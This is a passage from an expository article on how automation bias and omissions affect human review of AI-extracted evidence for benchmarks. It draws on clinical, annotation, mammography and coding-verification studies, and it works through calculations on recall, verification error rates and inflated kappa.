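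The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received clean ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had clean advice on three of the six cases, so the errors probably lowered scores by nearer 28 points on the cases they affected. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline.

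Physicians may do worse partly because they don't know which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians received the same mix of three sound and three flawed recommendations. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgments. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

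Expertise can also look more protective than it is. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 points when shown without an explanation and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. The physicians' accuracy held up when the AI was wrong, but without AI their first-choice diagnosis had been right only 11.5% of the time. Swapping one wrong diagnosis for another doesn't lower accuracy, so the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence that they resisted the AI's wrong suggestions.

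A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research from the lead author's department, reports that the students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Reviewers of an extractor's list normally see its suggestions first too.

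The closest parallel to reviewing evidence that a model has extracted is an experiment with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering alone, each physician saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

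In 48 of those decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them, and the citations seem to have made a big difference. When none of the cited passages appeared to support the model's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to believe it may have read the passages generously. But extractors often supply the same kind of evidence by placing a quotation and its location beside each finding. A quotation can be genuine and on the right subject without establishing the finding, and experts who treat it as proof are taking the kind of shortcut Lyberg and colleagues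 described.

For a benchmark builder, asking whether reviewers could answer the question without the suggestion is probably more useful than asking whether they are experts. A Kiswahili teacher who can say from memory how many consonant sounds a word has may have little basis for checking whether the extractor assigned a rule to the right school grade, and might well accept the suggested grade.

### When pre-annotation works well

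Some of the best-designed research favors pre-annotation. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, tested pre-annotation on Czech sentences. Annotators linked every word to the word it depends on grammatically and labeled the relation, for example as subject or object. They did half of the work from scratch and the other half by correcting the output of a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure.

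Four annotators worked on eight texts of 1,250 words each. For each text, two annotated from scratch and the other two corrected the parser's version. Everyone used both methods but never saw the same text twice. This design kept differences between texts, or between fast and slow annotators, from favoring either method.

Without any other aids, annotators got 95.0% of the links and labels right when they started from the parser's output and 94.5% when they started from scratch. Each figure is uncertain by about half a point, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of quality but not a large one. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when they used the parser, which Mikulová and colleagues attribute partly to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgments. Across the whole experiment, work from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as work with the parser. The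 team expected the assisted setup to save about 2,000 hours on each annotation pass through the full two-million-word collection.

The people who wrote the annotation guidelines made this experiment's answer key by comparing all four versions of each text and settling the differences. If both assisted annotators accepted a parser error, the versions made from scratch would usually differ from theirs and reveal the error, so the key did not simply favor the parser.

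In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (Kuo, Huh and colleagues, 2018), a physician and a graduate student marked 87 kinds of information in 84 clinical notes. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the pair scored 0.896 with pre-annotation in a new tool and 0.820 without it in an older one. But the physician who made the answer key had also used the new tool and its pre-annotations, so some of the advantage could come from the annotators and the key sharing the same machine errors.

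Mikulová and colleagues cite another favorable result, from 1993 work on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English sentences. Pre-annotation made annotation faster and more accurate. Beck's dissertation, *Improving annotation quality* (2025), reports that having non-experts check a language model's annotations of emissions figures can greatly reduce the need for experts.

Several features of the Czech task may explain why the annotators did not simply adopt the parser's mistakes. The parser made fairly few, getting about 91% of links and labels right on 2,000 sentences from the same source, although it did somewhat worse on the experiment's texts because some of the rules had changed. The annotators also knew the rules well, as their 94.5% accuracy from scratch shows, while many of Beck and colleagues' workers were unfamiliar with the rules for their own task.

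The annotators could also check and correct the parser's suggestions easily. They had the whole sentence on the screen and could fix an error by dragging a word to a new place in the diagram or pressing a key to change its label, so rejecting a suggestion took little more effort than accepting it. By contrast, a reviewer who doubts an extractor's finding may have to open a long document and read several pages.

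The Czech task also had a fixed number of items, because every word needs one link and one label. The parser could assign the wrong link or label but could not omit a word, so the annotators had a complete list of decisions to check. Reviewers have no such list when an extractor reads 200 documents for findings, so good results on Czech syntax are weak evidence of how well they would notice a missing finding.

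## Why missing items go unnoticed

A reviewer can check a wrong row by opening the passage it cites. A missing finding has no row citing a passage, so someone can find it only by rereading the documents.

Rereading the documents takes far more work than checking the extracted rows. Suppose the 200 documents in the invented example average 20 pages each. Checking the 450 rows means reading 450 short passages, or perhaps 225 pages of text. Looking for the 80 missing findings means reading all 4,000 pages to find about one every 50 pages.

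It is also harder to know when to stop looking for missing findings. A reviewer has checked the whole list after row 450, but can't tell whether any findings are still missing from it.

### How findings get lost

Evidence can go missing in at least six ways. The examples here imagine a benchmark about a blood-pressure drug.

| Type of omission | Example | Where a person could notice it |
|---|---|---|
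| Discarded source | The filter drops a trial because its abstract doesn't name the drug | The pile of rejected documents |
| Skipped passage | The extractor copies the results table but misses a sentence about kidney damage in three patients | The page with that sentence |
| Dropped qualification | The row says the drug prevents strokes, while the paper says it does so in patients under 60 | The passage cited in the row |
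| Absent category | The list covers benefits, doses and costs, but has no heading for why patients stop taking the drug | The papers, read without the headings in mind |
| Over-merged items | Separate findings on strokes and heart attacks become one row about "cardiovascular events" | The two passages, read side by side |
| Length limit | The prompt allows ten findings per paper, and this paper has fourteen | The paper itself, or a run of lists that all stop at ten |

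A reviewer has a fair chance of catching a dropped qualification, because the missing words are in the passage the row cites. A reviewer also has a fair chance of catching merged findings if the row cites both passages. The other four types of omission leave no row to check.

If a paper is kept only when a model finds every required detail in it, one missed detail removes the whole paper, so a model that finds most details can still discard most of the papers. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used AI to repeat an existing human review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. Their software had no function for screening full papers, so they improvised by having a language model search each paper for five things, such as the patient group and the type of study, and kept the paper only if the model found all five.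 This kept just 17 of the 61 papers in the human review. If the five searches failed independently, a success rate of 77% on each would be enough to produce that result, because 0.77⁵ is about 0.27.

A skipped passage may be only a sentence long. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a paper on knee surgery might list most of the additional operations in a table but mention one, done on a few patients, only in the text. A model that takes its answer from the table produces a plausible entry that is missing an operation.

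Length limits can be deliberate, like the cap of eight scoring criteria per question in *ResearchQA*. A reviewer who receives eight good criteria may not know whether the cap excluded a strong ninth.

Losses also build up from one step to the next. If a filter keeps 95% of the relevant documents, the extractor lists 90% of the findings in them, and merging preserves 98% of those, the final recall is

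$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.84.$$

None of the three steps looks bad on its own, but together they lose about 80 of 500 findings. This estimate assumes that the discarded documents have as many findings, on average, as the others.

### The 500 findings after review

The extractor in the invented example listed 420 of the 500 true findings and 30 wrong ones. Suppose careful reviewers go through the list and reject 20 of the 30 wrong rows, along with 8 true ones they misjudge. They also add 8 of the 80 missing findings, perhaps because they noticed them while checking nearby passages.

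| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| True findings listed | 420 | 420 |
| Wrong rows listed | 30 | 10 |
| True findings missing | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 93% | 98% |
| Recall | 84% | 84% |

The reviewers removed two thirds of the wrong rows, but the 8 findings they added only offset the 8 they deleted. Missing findings made up 73% of all faults before the review and 89% afterward.

The reviewers did their task well, and anyone reading a log of their 36 changes would rightly think them conscientious. But even if they had found 20 of the missing findings instead of 8, recall would have risen only to 86%.

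Missed findings that reviewers discover by accident are also likely to be near ones already on the list. Reviewers checking rows have no reason to open a document that produced no rows, although the extractor may have failed most badly there.

### Experts who start from a model's list

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts in international policy read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they covered. Two worked unaided. The other two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had found in the interviews and its labels for each paragraph. Each pair then agreed on a joint list, with 27 topics for the unaided pair and 12 for the aided pair. The aided experts mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and seldom came up with new ones.

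All four experts then settled on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in any form on the model's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. They reached the final list because two people had read the interviews without seeing the model's topics. Policing and surveillance took up only about 6% of the interview material, but the experts insisted on including it. Civil society advocacy took up 16%, so not all the missing topics were minor.

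The model had also merged some topics that the experts wanted to keep separate, and two topics on the final list came from splitting broader ones. More often, though, the experts combined topics, and five topics on the final list each include two or more of the model's.

The difference between 27 and 12 topics makes the model's influence look larger than it probably was. Working alone, the unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts listed 14 and 12. The unaided pair then kept every topic either expert had found, while the aided pair cut 20 different topics down to 12. Some of the gap therefore comes from how each pair combined its lists. The pairs also worked from different interviews, and one pair may prefer broader topics than the other.

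The second stage was a better comparison. The experts assigned the 20 final topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. For each interview, one expert worked with the model's suggestions and another worked without them. With suggestions, the experts' average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute. Measured against the experts' labels, the model's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%. The model's labels were identical in both comparisons, so its scores improved only because the aided experts' labels were closer to them.

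For every 100 labels that the model assigned, the unaided experts assigned about 31 that it had not, and the aided experts about 19. The aided experts added fewer labels in all four interviews. Some of the extra labels may have been unnecessary, but there was no independent answer key to show which.

This is a very small study. Each comparison in the second stage is between two people, and the average speeds leave out one of the four experts, who was interrupted. The study also used only one model, from early 2024, on one subject. The results show that a model's list can narrow what experts look for, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

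*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) had more participants and measured additions directly. The researchers asked 18 clinicians, most in their last two years of medical school, to mark every medical term in sections of hospital notes and link it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the first round, everyone had to find the terms themselves. In the second, most of them received notes in which software had already marked about three quarters of the terms. The software marked only terms that exactly matched a vocabulary entry, and the clinicians had to find the rest.

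Clinicians with the marks found a median of 58% of the remaining terms, while those without them found 74%. Compared with their own first round, clinicians with marks found 12% fewer of these harder terms on average, and the others found 4% more. Only one person did better on them with the marks than without.

The difference was largest for compound terms, where the medians were 31% with marks and 64% without. Everyone who worked without marks tagged "decompensated CHF" (heart failure that has suddenly worsened), but only half of those with marks did. This may be because a mark on part of a phrase makes the whole phrase look finished. The equivalent error in an extractor's list of findings would be a finding that appears without its qualification.

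The clinicians didn't notice that they were finding fewer of the unmarked terms. They all said the marks had made those terms easier to find. One reported double-checking for unmarked parts, but still found only 37% of the unmarked terms, down from 63%. The drop was unrelated to how well people had done in the first round, so hiring the best annotators may not prevent it.

Only three clinicians worked without marks in the second round, so the comparison between groups is weak. The comparison with each person's own earlier work is stronger and supports the same conclusion.

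Total recall was still slightly higher when clinicians worked with the software's marks. They accepted more than 99% of the correct marks, while clinicians working without marks overlooked about 11% of the same terms. Pre-annotation raised recall by roughly 10 points on the three quarters of terms the software could recognize and lowered it by 16 points on the remaining quarter. A team that measured only total recall would correctly conclude that pre-annotation had helped, but would not see that the remaining omissions were now concentrated in the terms that are hardest for software to recognize.

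### When an alert or a mark is missing

Many medical systems flag possible problems and leave people to find any others. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list had one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. Sometimes the prescribing software gave a correct alert, sometimes it had no alerts, and sometimes it missed the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one.

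| | Missed the unsafe drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert system | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Failed alert and false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed the unsafe drug 28.7 percentage points more often when the alert failed than when they had no alerts. They knew the alerts were occasionally wrong, had been told to check every drug, and could open a reference guide from the prescribing screen. But many seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that a drug was safe. The false alert may have made this worse, because a student who had already dealt with one problem could easily assume it was the only one.

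Students did about as badly with three drugs and a short patient history as with eight drugs and a long one. This suggests that shortening the documents may not help reviewers notice gaps.

Experienced professionals can make the same mistake. In Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, 20 professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases with software that marks suspicious areas. Thirty of the cases were cancers, which the researchers chose so that the software had failed on 20 of the 30, either leaving the image unmarked or marking the wrong place. The readers recognized only 52% of the cancers on average. Nineteen other readers then examined the same cases without the software and did significantly better, especially on the cancers it had failed to mark.

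The researchers added the second group only after the first group's surprising result, so they couldn't assign readers to groups at random. But the two groups had similar experience and saw the same images.

The first group had previously used the software on cases where it missed only about a third of cancers. The researchers then raised the share it missed to two thirds and disguised the change as well as they could. Benchmark reviewers could face a similar change. An extractor might do well on the first hundred documents, all journal articles, and badly on the next hundred, all scanned government reports. The reviewers would have no obvious sign that they should search harder.

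Warnings help in some conditions. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, taught volunteers with no medical training to recognize a few cancers and gave them software that was often wrong. A mild warning about its mistakes made no difference. A strong warning, with an instruction to ignore the software's marks, reduced the number of cancers people missed when the marks were in the wrong place. But when cancers appeared in only 10% of the images instead of half, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

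Earlier experiments cited by Kunar and Watson found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. An omission that occurs once in 50 pages is rarer than any target in their tests, so telling reviewers that the extractor omits findings may not help them much.

Some mammogram research has found a benefit from software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had not been caught at screening. They identified cancer in 42.1% of readings with software and 32.2% without it, although the software marked the right place in only 16 of the 31 cancers. They also raised more false alarms with the software. Help with the marked cases can outweigh any harm on the others, as with Levy and colleagues' clinicians.

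Whether software helps reviewers may depend on their skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed data from 50 people who had read 180 mammograms with and without software. The software helped the weaker readers and hindered the strongest. If the same is true of annotation, an average across all reviewers could hide worse performance among the experts most likely to find what the extractor missed.

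### How much recent extractors leave out

How serious this is depends on how much there is to miss. The best figures come from systematic reviews, where researchers gather every study on a question and record the same types of details from each one in a form.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 36 papers about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The models left out a great deal. Most of their errors on patient outcomes were missing values, and invented values were much less common. The team ran the models in May and June 2024, so the results are out of date.

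Newer AI models omit less. *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* compares several generations of them on copying the parameters of molecular models from 21 papers, which is a different task from systematic reviewing. The share of missing values fell from 26% with GPT-4o to less than 1% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Source | Model | What was missing |
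|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues (history) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% of outcome values |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 30% of outcome values |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% of outcome values |
| *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* | GPT-4o (history) | 26% of parameters |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% of parameters |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% of parameters |
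| | Claude 4 Sonnet | Under 1% of parameters |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | A commercial review platform | 8% of items missing, another 5% incomplete |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 7% of fields only partly correct from both models, mostly through missing details |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models across studies. Even within one study, the share of missing items varies by type of information. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found that 8% of items were missing overall, but 18% of patient characteristics were.

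Vivekanantha and colleagues ran two models on the same 384 fields from eight knee-surgery papers. Both gave a fully correct answer in 82% of fields. They report that at least one model did so in 95%, but the counts in their breakdown add up to 339 fields, or 88%. In 28 fields, both models were only partly right. Most of the partly correct answers lacked a detail, such as the range around an average. A team that checked only the fields where the models disagreed could miss many of these omissions, because the models may not disagree when both leave out the same detail.

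The researchers consider such gaps easy to fill, which seems right given their form. A reviewer who sees an average with no range beside it knows what to look for, and can find the range by searching the paper for the average.

Scores also depend heavily on how answers are graded. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the reference answer exactly in 56.4% of cases and GPT 5.2 in 46.5%. These figures can't go in the table because an exact-match score doesn't separate omissions from other errors. Still, they suggest that the success on knee surgery won't carry over to every subject.

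Some evidence is only visible when passages are compared. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and two smaller models with experts on 24 papers about a virus and breast cancer. Two models' answers to structured questions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The models' most persistent weaknesses were judging the papers' methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. A contradiction between pages 3 and 12, for example, is easy to leave out because each page looks fine by itself.

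Most of these studies used forms with fields that the researchers had chosen in advance. Fixed fields make extraction easier and help the reviewer notice a missing value, because its box is empty. When a benchmark builder asks for every important finding in a document, a missing finding leaves no visible gap in the list. Zabaleta and Lin tested models on a task closer to this, and the models missed most of the reported results. A 1% omission rate on fixed fields is therefore no reason to expect the same rate on an open-ended list.

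### Do people fill gaps better than they reject errors?

In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) argue that people find it harder to spot a wrong item among plausible ones than to notice that something is missing, so an extractor should list only what it is fairly sure of and let people complete the rest. Their system, which turns maintenance flowcharts into data by detecting the boxes and the arrows between them, works this way. About 86% of the arrows it reports are correct, but it finds only 55% of the arrows in the charts.

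Gil de Avalle and colleagues didn't test this claim on reviewers and leave that for future work. Their argument relies on earlier reviews of automation bias, but they describe an omission error as noticing missing information, the opposite of the usual meaning. They also report that training reduces commission errors but does little to reduce omission errors.

The claim may still be true of flowcharts. A chart fits on a page or two, and a missing arrow often leaves a visible gap, such as a yes-or-no question with only one exit. With 45% of the arrows missing, the output was clearly incomplete. An extractor's list of findings has no such visible gaps, so it looks complete even at 84% recall.

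Three experiments let us compare the two abilities directly. Two are Levy and colleagues' study of hospital notes and Lyell and colleagues' study of prescribing. In the third, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add new ones.

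| | Wrong items that people rejected | Missing items that people found |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 67% of wrongly marked terms | 58% of unmarked terms |
| Lyell and colleagues | 36% of false alerts | 22% of unsafe drugs with no alert |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 49% of false alarms | 38% of missed cancers |

In all three studies, people were better at rejecting errors than at finding omissions. The gap in Sossavi and colleagues' results could be chance, because the first reader missed a cancer in only 52 readings. It could also arise because cancers that one reader misses are probably hard for the next one too. The material in each study was short enough for people to look at all of it again, so reviewers with 200 long documents would probably find a smaller share of what was missing.

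The radiologists were also more skeptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When the first reader was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI, mainly because they dismissed its false alarms. Distrusting an AI's marks doesn't necessarily make people search the unmarked areas more carefully.

In one comparison, which favors Gil de Avalle and colleagues, wrong advice did more damage than missing advice. Compared with having no alerts, a false alert raised the share of students who left out a safe drug by 57 percentage points, while a failed alert raised the share who missed an unsafe one by 29 points. The second increase was smaller partly because students missed almost half the unsafe drugs even without an alert system, which left less room for a failed alert to make things worse. Every omission that remains after review harms a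 benchmark's answer key, including those that experts would have made anyway.

The same experiments can help decide how cautious an extractor should be. Suppose it has found a possible item and thinks there is a chance $p$ that the item is right. Let $a$ be how much listing a wrong item raises the chance that it ends up in the answer key, and $m$ how much leaving out a right item raises the chance that it ends up missing. If both mistakes are equally bad, listing the item is the better choice when $p \cdot m > (1-p) \cdot a$, or

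$$p > \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

In the prescribing experiment, an alert corresponds to a listed item. A false alert raised the rate of wrong decisions from 7.4% to 64.3%, so $a$ is 56.9 points. The rate of missed errors was 8.3% with a correct alert and 77.8% when the alert failed, so $m$ is 69.5 points. The threshold is therefore 56.9/(56.9 + 69.5), or 45%. The mammogram figures give 44%, and the hospital notes give about 45%.

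The close agreement is partly luck. In the mammograms and hospital notes, the items the machine missed were probably already harder to find, which inflates $m$ and makes the threshold too low. The prescribing figure is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned the alerts at random. If a wrong entry does twice as much harm as a missing one, all three thresholds rise to a little over 60%. Reviewers may also check less carefully as the list gets longer, which would raise the threshold.

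An extractor that lists only near-certain items is probably too cautious unless wrong entries are much more harmful than missing ones. Levy and colleagues and Gil de Avalle's team both recommend putting precision before recall. Levy's group does so because its clinicians kept a third of the wrongly marked terms, but those clinicians also missed 42% of the terms the software had failed to mark.

Lowering the threshold recovers findings that the extractor identified but excluded, but not findings in documents that the filter discarded or in sentences that the extractor skipped.

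## Why agreement after seeing the same suggestion proves little

A benchmark team can have two experts review the same material and report how often they agree, as a sign that the answer key is sound. Their agreement is good evidence if they worked separately, because two people seldom make the same mistake by chance. But if both started from the same extractor's list, they may agree only because both accepted what the extractor wrote.

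### Dependent and independent verification

In dependent verification, as in the survey coding described earlier, the second coder can see the first coder's work. In *independent verification*, the second coder codes the same records without seeing that work, and someone then compares the two results. An expert who reviews an extractor's rows is doing dependent verification.

*An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, by Harris, summarizes what the US National Center for Health Statistics and the Census Bureau had learned about the two methods. Dependent verifiers tended to agree with the first coder, and in some cases they passed as many as 70% of the wrong codes. They almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Dependent verification worked better for plain facts such as sex, age and place of birth than for medical conditions, which take long training to code.

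A verifier who misses errors makes bad work look acceptable. The Center accepted or rejected each batch of records by counting the errors in a sample. Under one sampling plan that Harris describes, a batch with 14% of its codes wrong would pass 5% of the time if the verifier caught every error, but 71% of the time if the verifier caught half.

### Six coders for each death certificate

*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared dependent and independent checking on the same death certificates. The Center's coders assigned each medical condition on a certificate a number from a standard classification of diseases. The measured error rate had risen from 2.5% to 3.2% when the Center switched from dependent checking in 1973 to independent checking in 1974, with almost the same staff and instructions.

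The study used 30 of the 472 batches that coders had processed between July 1974 and March 1975. From these it took the certificates that had already gone through quality control, 8,973 in all. Six people coded each one:

- the original coder
- two coders who had checked the original coder's work by coding the certificate separately
- a dependent verifier, who saw the original codes
- an expert who saw the original codes and those of one of the two checkers
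- an expert who saw nobody's codes

| Source of the estimate | Original coder's error rate, as first measured | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who saw no codes | 5.37% | 4.27% |
| Expert who saw two coders' codes | 4.11% | 3.60% |
| The same expert, counting only codes on which those two coders disagreed | 3.05% | |
| Dependent verifier | 4.24% | 3.67% |
| Majority of the original coder and the two checkers | 3.75% | |

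For the experts, the adjustment removes errors they had wrongly attributed to the original coder. Harris and French treat 4.27% as the best estimate of the true rate. The same six experts worked in both roles, on different batches, so the codes they could see probably contributed a good deal to the lower figure of 3.60%.

The 3.05% is lower still because it is calculated as if an expert settled only the disagreements between two coders, which would be a cheaper system. About a quarter of the errors this expert counted were on codes where the original coder and a checker had agreed, so the cheaper system would never have sent them to an expert. The two coders had not seen each other's work, but they could still make the same mistake for the same reason, because they had read the same certificate, sometimes in bad handwriting, and followed the same instructions, which were vague in places.

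The dependent verifiers' first figure, 4.24%, was close to 4.27% only by luck, because the errors they missed were nearly offset by the correct codes they marked as wrong. The original coders had made 1,180 errors. The verifiers found 811, missed 369, and marked 357 correct codes as wrong, so they reported 1,168 errors in total.

Harris and French give two reasons why the verifiers reported so many errors. The verifiers knew they were in a special study and that analysts would review their work, and they were under no time pressure. In 1973, the Center had paid cash awards for high output, and a verifier had to retype a record only when changing it. A verifier in 1973 could also change a doubtful code without recording an error against the original coder, but the study counted every difference as an error. Harris and French discovered this discrepancy only after the coding was finished, and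 removing an estimated 156 such errors gave the adjusted 3.67%. They doubted that dependent verification could do as well in everyday use.

The "true" rate has its own uncertainty, since the experts made mistakes too and nobody could check the adjustments for them.

This dependent review corrected the codes fairly well. Of the verifiers' 1,168 changes, 69% were fixes. If every fix supplied the right code, the error rate would have fallen from about 4.3% to 2.6%. But the review worked as a measure of how many codes were wrong only because two large mistakes cancelled out. Likewise, a benchmark team can improve its answer key by having experts review an extractor's rows and still not know how good the key is.

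Seeing earlier codes also made the experts look more accurate. When two experts disagreed, Harris and French credited whichever one matched at least three of the other four coders. By this standard, the experts were wrong on 0.56% of codes when they had seen other people's work and 1.26% when they had not, and all six did better with access. But the expert with access had seen the work of two of those four coders, which Harris and French say favored that expert. A team that scored its reviewers against an answer key built from the suggestions they had seen would get similarly inflated accuracy scores.

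Agreement between coders who worked separately was much better evidence. Harris reports that a code was right 98.5% of the time when all three regular coders gave it, and just under 80% of the time when only two did.

### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suppose each item in a dataset has five possible labels. Two blind annotators each get 10% of the items wrong, and their errors are spread evenly over the four wrong labels. They are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items, and they pick the same wrong label in a quarter of those cases, or 0.25% of all items.

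Now suppose two reviewers see the suggestions of a model that is wrong on 10% of items. Each reviewer has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, otherwise corrects it, and never changes a correct one. Earlier studies that Harris and French cite found that dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, so 40% is not pessimistic. Both reviewers accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the model's errors, which is 1.6% of all items.

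These reviewers get 4% of their labels wrong, compared with 10% for the blind annotators, so a fairer comparison is with blind annotators who also get 4% wrong. Two such annotators would give the same wrong label on only 0.04% of items. At equal accuracy, the shared suggestion leads to 40 times as many wrong labels that both people agree on.

Papers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

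$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With five equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.2.

| | Wrong labels per person | Same wrong label from both | Agreement | Kappa |
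|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind annotators | 10% | 0.25% | 81.3% | 0.77 |
| More accurate blind annotators | 4% | 0.04% | 92.2% | 0.90 |
| Reviewers who accept 40% of the model's errors | 4% | 1.6% | 95.2% | 0.94 |
| Reviewers who accept everything | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1.00 |

The reviewers who accept everything are exactly as inaccurate as the blind annotators in the top row, yet their kappa is perfect. Kappa's correction for chance uses only label frequencies, so it can't show whether two people reached the same answer independently or copied the same suggestion.

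This matters most when a team sends only the disagreements to a third person. The blind annotators in the top row disagree on 18.75% of the items, and if the third person settles all of these correctly, 0.25% of the finished key is wrong. With the same third person, reviewers who accept 40% of the model's errors disagree on only 4.8% of the items, but 1.6% of the key is wrong. Their kappa is much higher, but their key has more than six times as many errors.

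Even 1.6% is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers let through 18% of simple slips but 69% of errors that could be caught only by knowing the rules. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting an error in the easier half of a model's errors and a 70% chance in the harder half. The average is still 40%, but both reviewers accept (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 25% of the errors, or 2.5% of all items, and most of these are errors that need an expert to catch.

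Kappa also leaves out the 80 missing findings in the invented example, because it measures agreement only on the 450 rows that the two reviewers saw.

### Agreement between models from different labs

Some benchmark builders use agreement between models to decide which facts are reliable enough to keep. *IPO Finance Agent* (Benhenda, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark about the long filings that companies publish before they first sell shares to the public. Five models from four labs answer each question, and one of them, GLM-5.1, splits the answers into single facts. A fact counts as a core fact for the scoring criteria only if models from at least two labs gave it, so agreement between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, which come from the same lab, isn't enough. GLM-5.1 then checks the draft criteria for gaps and faults, and a human expert reviews the final version against the filing.

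This rule should remove most facts that a single model made up, but it also removes true facts that only one lab's models found. If each of the four labs' models independently have a 60% chance of mentioning an easy fact, at least two labs' models will mention it 82% of the time. For a hard fact with a 20% chance per lab, the figure is only 18%. When GLM-5.1 identifies a gap in the criteria, the software searches the five models' answers again, not the filing. A fact that none of the models mentioned can therefore enter the criteria only if the expert adds it.

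Benhenda includes the expert review partly to catch biases that the models share. The more often models from different labs make the same mistake, the more that review matters.

### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. For each pair of models, it measured how often they picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

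Two smaller checks gave similar results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on graduate-level science questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on questions about images.

| | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
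|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Ding | 50–71% | 27–38% |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | 64–74% | 26–27% |

Ding's figures are based on only 12 to 15 questions for each pair of models. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer keys, and Ding identifies a few questions where this looks likely. But the pattern is the same across very different collections of models.

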